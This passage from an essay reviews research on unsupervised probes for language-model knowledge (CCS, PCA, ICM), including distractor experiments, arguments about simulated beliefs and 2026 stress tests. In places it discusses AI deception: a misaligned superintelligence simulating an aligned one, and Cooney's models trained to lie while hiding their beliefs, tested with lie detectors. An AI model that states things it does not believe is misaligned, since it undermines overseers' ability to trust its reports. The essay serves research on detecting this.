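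A third experiment removed the repeated word. Farquhar and colleagues used topic classification and started each prompt with three examples answered by Alice. In the standard version, Alice answers all three correctly. In the modified version, Alice is an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever the text is about a company. Given the sentence "Phase is an audio Company" and the choices "Company" and "Animal", she picks "Animal". The prompt then gives a new text and ends with Alice choosing 1 or 2.

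Half of the new texts were about companies and half were about the other thirteen topics. The team used only the texts on other topics to decide which of a probe's two groups meant "choice 1". If they had also used the company texts, swapping all the probe's answers could have hidden its errors on companies.

With the standard prompt, accuracy was high on both halves. With the anti-capitalist prompt, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but remained accurate on other topics, which rules out a general breakdown of the method. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the right answer about companies. The team argued that they were still sensitive to the change, because a plot of the activations showed four clusters that a method could have divided by Alice's opinion. The plot shows only how these methods could fail.

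Results from the other models gave little support. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with both prompts. The team suspected that repeating Alice's view would change this but did not test it. On T5-11B, CCS seemed mostly to detect whether a text was about a company with either prompt.

The wording of the prompt is a further problem. It states outright that Alice always answers wrongly about companies, so her opinion is hardly implicit. Each text also ends by reporting what Alice says, and given the prompt, it is true that she says "Choice 2" when the right topic is choice 1. A probe that perfectly tracked whether the text was true could therefore give Alice's answers too. The result shows that CCS may find the answer to a different question from the one the experimenter has in mind, but it is weaker evidence that CCS picks out a character's false belief over the truth.

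Burns and colleagues had also put absurdly wrong answers before their questions, and CCS had stayed accurate on UnifiedQA. That result is compatible with DeepMind's, because the wrong answers had no connection with the questions that followed and so gave the probe no new way to divide them. Alice's dislike of companies does give the probe a new way to divide the texts, because it reverses the expected answer for half of them.

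The DeepMind team also looked for clear cases where CCS found someone else's beliefs. In the companion post, Farquhar and colleagues described a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. The probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. The team listed several possible reasons, including a bug, a model too weak to notice the pattern, and probes that did not carry over to the texts used to interpret them. Most of the team still thought their hypothesis was 90–95% likely to be correct, and one member thought it was 75% likely, though all were less confident than before. The experiments on Alice come closest to testing whether CCS finds the beliefs of simulated characters, but they do not settle the question.

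### Three wordings of the same prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment with no distractor, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They paired each question with a true or false answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They compared this plain prompt with two others. In one, taken word for word from the TruthfulQA paper, a Professor Smith has instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths. The other gives the same instructions without the professor.

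On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with either set of instructions, especially for PCA and k-means, so the improvement did not depend on mentioning the professor. T5-11B's accuracy stayed mostly at chance, and the differences between prompts were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL.

An instruction to read questions literally could make a difference even if these methods detect knowledge, though the team argued that it should not. The instruction may change what the model computes, and not just which feature the probe picks out. Burns and colleagues had said that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true, and a warning about myths might encourage it to do so. TruthfulQA had also found that the professor prompt improved the answers that models wrote.

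Choosing a prompt remains a problem in practice. The experimenters knew which prompt was best because they had the right answers. Someone using CCS on questions that nobody can answer couldn't check this, and the plain prompt that many people would choose first did worst.

### Why CCS and PCA often agree

Burns and colleagues designed CCS around the consistency of truth, whereas PCA uses only variation. If CCS's answers depended mainly on consistency, the two methods should often give different answers when there is a distractor. Farquhar and colleagues therefore measured how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer, averaging over ten CCS seeds. In every case, the two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

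Two methods can agree more often than chance predicts without having found the same feature. If two independent methods are each right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, they agree on 62.5%, because they are both right on 56.25% and both wrong on 6.25%. Now suppose that half of the questions are easy and both methods get them right, while on the other half they guess at random, independently of each other. Each method is still right 75% of the time, but they agree on 75% of questions.

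The similar accuracy of simpler methods supports the same conclusion. Farquhar and colleagues cited the researcher Scott Emmons, who observed in 2023 that PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. The averages that Burns and colleagues report, 70.1% for PCA and 71.2% for CCS, give a slightly higher ratio. Emmons concluded that most of CCS's success comes from the contrast pairs. If the two texts in a pair differ mainly in whether they are true, almost any method that looks for large differences will find truth. On Chinchilla, according to the companion post by Farquhar and colleagues, k-means did about as well as CCS and varied much less between seeds.

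But PCA does not ignore consistency entirely. Let $a$ be the score that a direction gives the "Yes" text and $b$ the score it gives the "No" text. PCA looks for the direction that maximises the variance of their difference:

$$\text{Var}(a - b) = \text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(a, b)$$

The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The covariance is negative when $a$ tends to be high where $b$ is low, so the last term rewards opposite scores, which resembles consistency. Emmons made this argument, and Varma found it plausible when Filan put it to him. It would explain why the two methods often agree without implying that consistency is useless.

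The formula also shows when PCA should fail. Suppose that along one direction both scores have a variance of 10 but are unrelated to each other, which gives 10 + 10 = 20. Along another direction, both have a variance of 3 but are always exact opposites, which gives 3 + 3 + 6 = 12. PCA picks the first direction, although only the second is consistent.

Schouten and Bloem found what looks like this failure on Llama-2-7b. When they took activations at the full stop after the answer, PCA scored 51% on statements about cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while CCS typically scored 98% and 93%. The direction with the second-greatest variation scored 97% and 92%, so truth was still easy to find. One of their own methods, which in effect keeps only the covariance term of the formula, scored 99% and 93%. On these datasets, CCS did not simply find the direction of greatest variation, and looking for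 opposite scores was enough to find the truth.

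## Whether better consistency tests would find knowledge

CCS uses only one rule of consistency, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Beliefs should follow many others. For example, someone who believes A, and believes that A implies B, should also believe B. Filan said that the attraction had been this general strategy more than CCS itself, because a test with more rules might rule out probes for "banana". Whether it would also find knowledge depends on how many other features in a model follow the same rules.

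### Burns's case for a short list

Burns expected models to have few truth-like features. His argument concerned future models that know more than people do. Suppose such a model reads a series of very hard questions, all answered correctly. The next answer is then likely to be correct too, so tracking whether the text is true would help the model predict it. Burns gave a 75–80% chance that such models would represent truth about as simply as current models represent truth-like features. Most of that probability depended on being able to adjust the prompt or the training to make this happen.

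A model trained on human text would also keep track of what a human would say. But it would have little reason to work out whether Bill Gates would agree with each statement it reads, unless the prompt mentioned him. Burns therefore thought that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, and that one could list them all by running CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new probe's answers to be uncorrelated with those of earlier probes. He usually imagined one to three bits of information remaining at this stage, or two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, seemed manageable to him.

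Burns hoped to choose among the candidates without labels too. On a question that no human can answer, the feature for what a human would say should give roughly 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should give a confident answer. Another candidate might represent what a misaligned AI system would say. Burns guessed that a model simulating a liar has to represent when the liar is lying. If so, the points where the honest and dishonest candidates disagree should be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest ones. He called this a rough sketch and expected parts of it to be wrong.

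### The argument from simulated beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues doubted both that the list would be short and that anyone could tell which entry was the model's own knowledge. They argued that predicting what people write requires working out what they believe. Varma gave Filan the example of a false statement that Republicans would endorse. If the surrounding text sounds Republican, it is useful for the model to represent both whether the statement is true and whether a Republican would accept it. The Republican's beliefs are also consistent, since someone who accepts a statement rejects its negation. Testing for more rules of logic would not distinguish those beliefs from the model's knowledge if the simulated Republican also reasons well.

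An early critic of the CCS paper had made a similar objection. The critic argued that because language models are good at role-play, they might have hundreds of truth-like features, one for each political outlook, and most of them might be wrong. The critic acknowledged that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the rest and wanted someone to test this.

Burns's way of excluding the feature that represents what a human would say works only if the simulated person doesn't know the answer. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that simulated agents need not be human. For instance, a misaligned superintelligence could probably model an aligned superintelligence very well, and that simulated agent would be just as confident about questions humans can't answer.

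The hardest case is a near copy of the system itself. Thinking through what would follow if one were wrong is an ordinary part of reasoning, so a capable system might represent an agent that shares all its beliefs except on the very question being asked. A line of probability theory shows why consistency can't separate the two. Let $P$ be the system's own probabilities, and let $A$ be the statement that the diamond in the 2021 thought experiment is safe. As long as $P(A)$ is below 1, one can define a second set of probabilities by assuming that $A$ is false:

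$$P'(X) = P(X \mid \text{not } A) = \frac{P(X \text{ and not } A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

These obey every law of probability that $P$ obeys. For any statement $X$, $P'(X)$ and $P'(\text{not } X)$ add to 1. But $P(A)$ might be 0.99 while $P'(A)$ is 0. The second set describes a consistent world in which a thief has taken the diamond and faked the footage. Both sets pass any test based only on the laws of probability. Filan called the idea of representing the world in which one is wrong a "pretty nice impossibility proof", provided the model represents both.

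That proviso matters because a model might be able to work out what a mistaken copy of itself would believe without representing it for every statement it reads, much as Burns said about Bill Gates. Farquhar and colleagues replied that models can represent extremely large numbers of other agents through superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They also thought that some features might appear only with a particular prompt. This would shorten the list for any one prompt, as Burns hoped, but the model's own knowledge might be missing from it.

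The DeepMind researchers acknowledged that these reasons were conceptual and lacked solid evidence. They had tried and failed to show CCS reporting a political group's mistaken beliefs.

The researchers also questioned whether a model's own beliefs would be consistent. Even approximating consistent probabilities over many connected statements is at least NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of statements grows. They suspected that building a dangerous superintelligence would be easier than building one with a mostly coherent picture of the world. If they are right, a strict test could reject the model's real but slightly inconsistent beliefs and accept a more consistent set that it only simulates.

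In a poll, five of the six authors put the chance that CCS would not directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy at over 95%, and the chance for unsupervised consistency methods in general at 70%. The lower figure makes sense because the theorems and experiments concern CCS and a few similar methods, and only the argument from simulated beliefs covers methods not yet invented.

Farquhar and colleagues named three things that would substantially change their minds. The first is evidence from a model's inner workings that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge. The second is an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge. The third is an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found, which they considered a central disagreement with Burns and colleagues.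 High accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't show that a method has found the model's own knowledge, because a simulated, well-informed human would also get most of them right.

### Where consistency might still help

The commenter who thought that a purely pretrained model has no knowledge of its own suggested that the closest thing would be the average opinion of all humans, before the model adjusts it to the kind of person who seems to be writing. The commenter would have looked for this average about halfway through the layers, and thought that something more like the model's own knowledge might arise once further training gives the model a consistent character. Burns had made a similar concession, guessing that current models represent roughly what a human would say is true and nothing beyond that. If so, experiments on models like Chinchilla can show that a method easily picks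 up the wrong feature, but they can't show whether it would find a model's own beliefs if the model had any.

Varma was more hopeful about modest goals than about a full solution. Citing a comment by Paul Christiano, he told Filan that researchers could combine consistency rules with labels for questions whose answers people know. Whenever a probe failed on a new kind of question, they would collect better labels for it, so the probe would never have to generalise very far. Varma expected this to work "pretty well up to some point". It might stop working once models use concepts that have no short explanation in human language, because nothing would then require a model to store them in a form that a simple probe can read.

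Varma also saw some hope in the idea that a model may have to compute what is true before it can compute what someone else believes. Truth might then appear in earlier layers or take fewer steps to compute. A reliable difference of this kind would be the first of the three findings, but in 2024 Varma knew of no good candidate.

Removing distractors is a more modest goal than finding knowledge. Cluster normalisation, Laurito and colleagues' method of normalising groups of similar texts separately, also helped when the prompt contained Alice's opinion. On Mistral-7B it raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.56 to 0.77, although PCA's accuracy rose only from 0.68 to 0.69. Even with ordinary normalisation, only a few of the CCS probes on this model tracked Alice's opinion, far fewer than on Chinchilla.

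They then repeated DeepMind's comparison of three wordings, using a dataset with many common misconceptions:

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on correct answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Cluster normalisation made no difference here. The supervised classifier did equally well with every wording, which suggests the plain prompt made the truth less prominent without making it less readable.

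### Internal Coherence Maximization

The strongest case for doing without labels came from a team that included Burns, Marks and Roger. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Instead of training a probe, ICM searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to a pretrained model, and then uses these labels to prompt or further train the same model. It gives each possible set of labels $D$ a score:

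$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example $x_i$, the model receives all the other examples with their labels, and the score rises with the probability the model assigns to the label $y_i$. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

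The search usually starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that is most likely under the model, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck early, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues compared the results with CCS and with training on labels from outside the model:

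| Task | CCS | ICM | Trained on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The outside labels were correct answers in the first two tasks and individual people's judgements in the third. ICM also reached about 80% at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, which matched training on correct labels. Human annotators scored 60%. This task is closer to the case that motivated the research, because training on people's labels would have made the model less accurate. The team also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a variant of ICM in place of human preference labels. On average it scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade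 human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse results on maths and code.

Wen and colleagues presented mutual predictability as an answer to DeepMind's critique, but it is only a partial answer. Labels assigned by coin toss can get a perfect score under the CCS loss, but they score badly under ICM because the model can't predict one coin toss from the others. However, labels based on any single concept that the model recognises are predictable. If a professor has given an opinion on every question, the labels "the professor agrees" and "the professor disagrees" are easy to predict from one another, and they contain no contradictions if the professor is consistent.

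The ICM team tested the method's limits with a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that it can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the model.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such methods work. It treats ICM and several related methods as searches for the behaviour that is most likely as a whole under a pretrained model, which guards against overfitting in the way a preference for simple explanations does. This comes close to meeting DeepMind's second request, a conceptual argument for the objective. But the argument supports good generalisation and doesn't show that the methods find knowledge, since a widespread human mistake can also be coherent and likely.

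Simpler methods also reproduced several of ICM's results. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested such methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They found that showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between asking it directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. On the maths and Alpaca tasks, training the model on its own first answers, with contradictions removed, came close to training on correct labels. Such examples probably help the model understand the task, which is useful but provides little evidence about hidden knowledge.

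They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. A user without the correct answers couldn't know when to stop. On TruthfulQA, the rule for detecting contradictions relied on which responses shared the same correct label, so one obviously false response could reveal the labels of the others. This may have inflated ICM's score, though Wen and colleagues had found that removing the consistency rule there made the results only moderately worse.

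Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe based on mutual predictability that performed about as well as CCS. This didn't surprise them, since both objectives favour a wide separation between the two groups of texts. ICM's lead over CCS may therefore come partly from prompting and training the whole model instead of reading its activations with a linear probe.

### The 2026 stress tests

The same group then built harder datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They tested CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training a probe on labelled easy questions (here, which of two numbers is larger) in the hope that it works on harder ones. ICM needed too much compute to run, so they replaced it with bootstrapped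 prompting, which repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples. Bootstrapped prompting needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

The first datasets paired each maths question with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added distractors of different strengths. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense. The researchers suggested that the professor's view was the most salient of these features, which fits DeepMind's account. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve results when the professor was mentioned. As with Alice, though, a method could have succeeded by matching the professor's number to one of the solutions, without representing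 anyone's belief.

The next distractors occurred naturally in the data. One dataset held political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy, and accuracy was unrelated to whether a statement leaned left or right. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method mostly found it. But every method except combinations of many PCA directions still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. This answers the objection that nobody adds "Banana" to real data, because the experimenters added nothing and stated plainly what they wanted. The result supports the claim about prominence. It gives weaker support to the argument from simulated beliefs, because a statement's political leaning is a property of the text and need not be anyone's view of whether the statement is true.

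Unbalanced data cause a separate problem for CCS. If every claim in the training data is false, every text ending in "Yes" is false and every text ending in "No" is true, so normalisation should remove the difference between true and false texts along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". On the maths problems, CCS and PCA surprisingly did as well or better when all the solutions were wrong, but clearly worse when all were right.

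A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malicious software. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so chance is 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use those examples, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller model. According to Canavan and colleagues, results were already poor with balanced data, partly because of distractors such as answer length.

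The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. The researchers measured what share of the total variation in scores came from the maths, where 50% means a method is equally confident about both. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%. CCS partly learned to separate maths from politics. According to a summary by Canavan and colleagues, bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

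Mixing CCS with labelled easy questions, the kind of combination Varma had thought promising, helped sometimes but not reliably. Combining many probes, in the hope that one of them tracks the truth, did not reliably help either. However, the labels came from a single, very simple task, and nobody collected new ones when a probe failed, a step Varma's proposal requires. Canavan and colleagues also did not test methods that retrain the model, or consistency rules more sophisticated than those of CCS, so the general claim that DeepMind's researchers considered 70% likely remains largely untested.

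None of these datasets contains a model known to believe one thing and say another. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 such models and checked their hidden beliefs by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. Cooney tested four lie detectors: two probes on activations, one detector based on the models' output probabilities, and a judge that read the written reasoning. On models that had only been prompted to lie, all four worked better the more capable the model was. On the 13 trained models, every detector except the judge did much worse. The judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up in their written reasoning.
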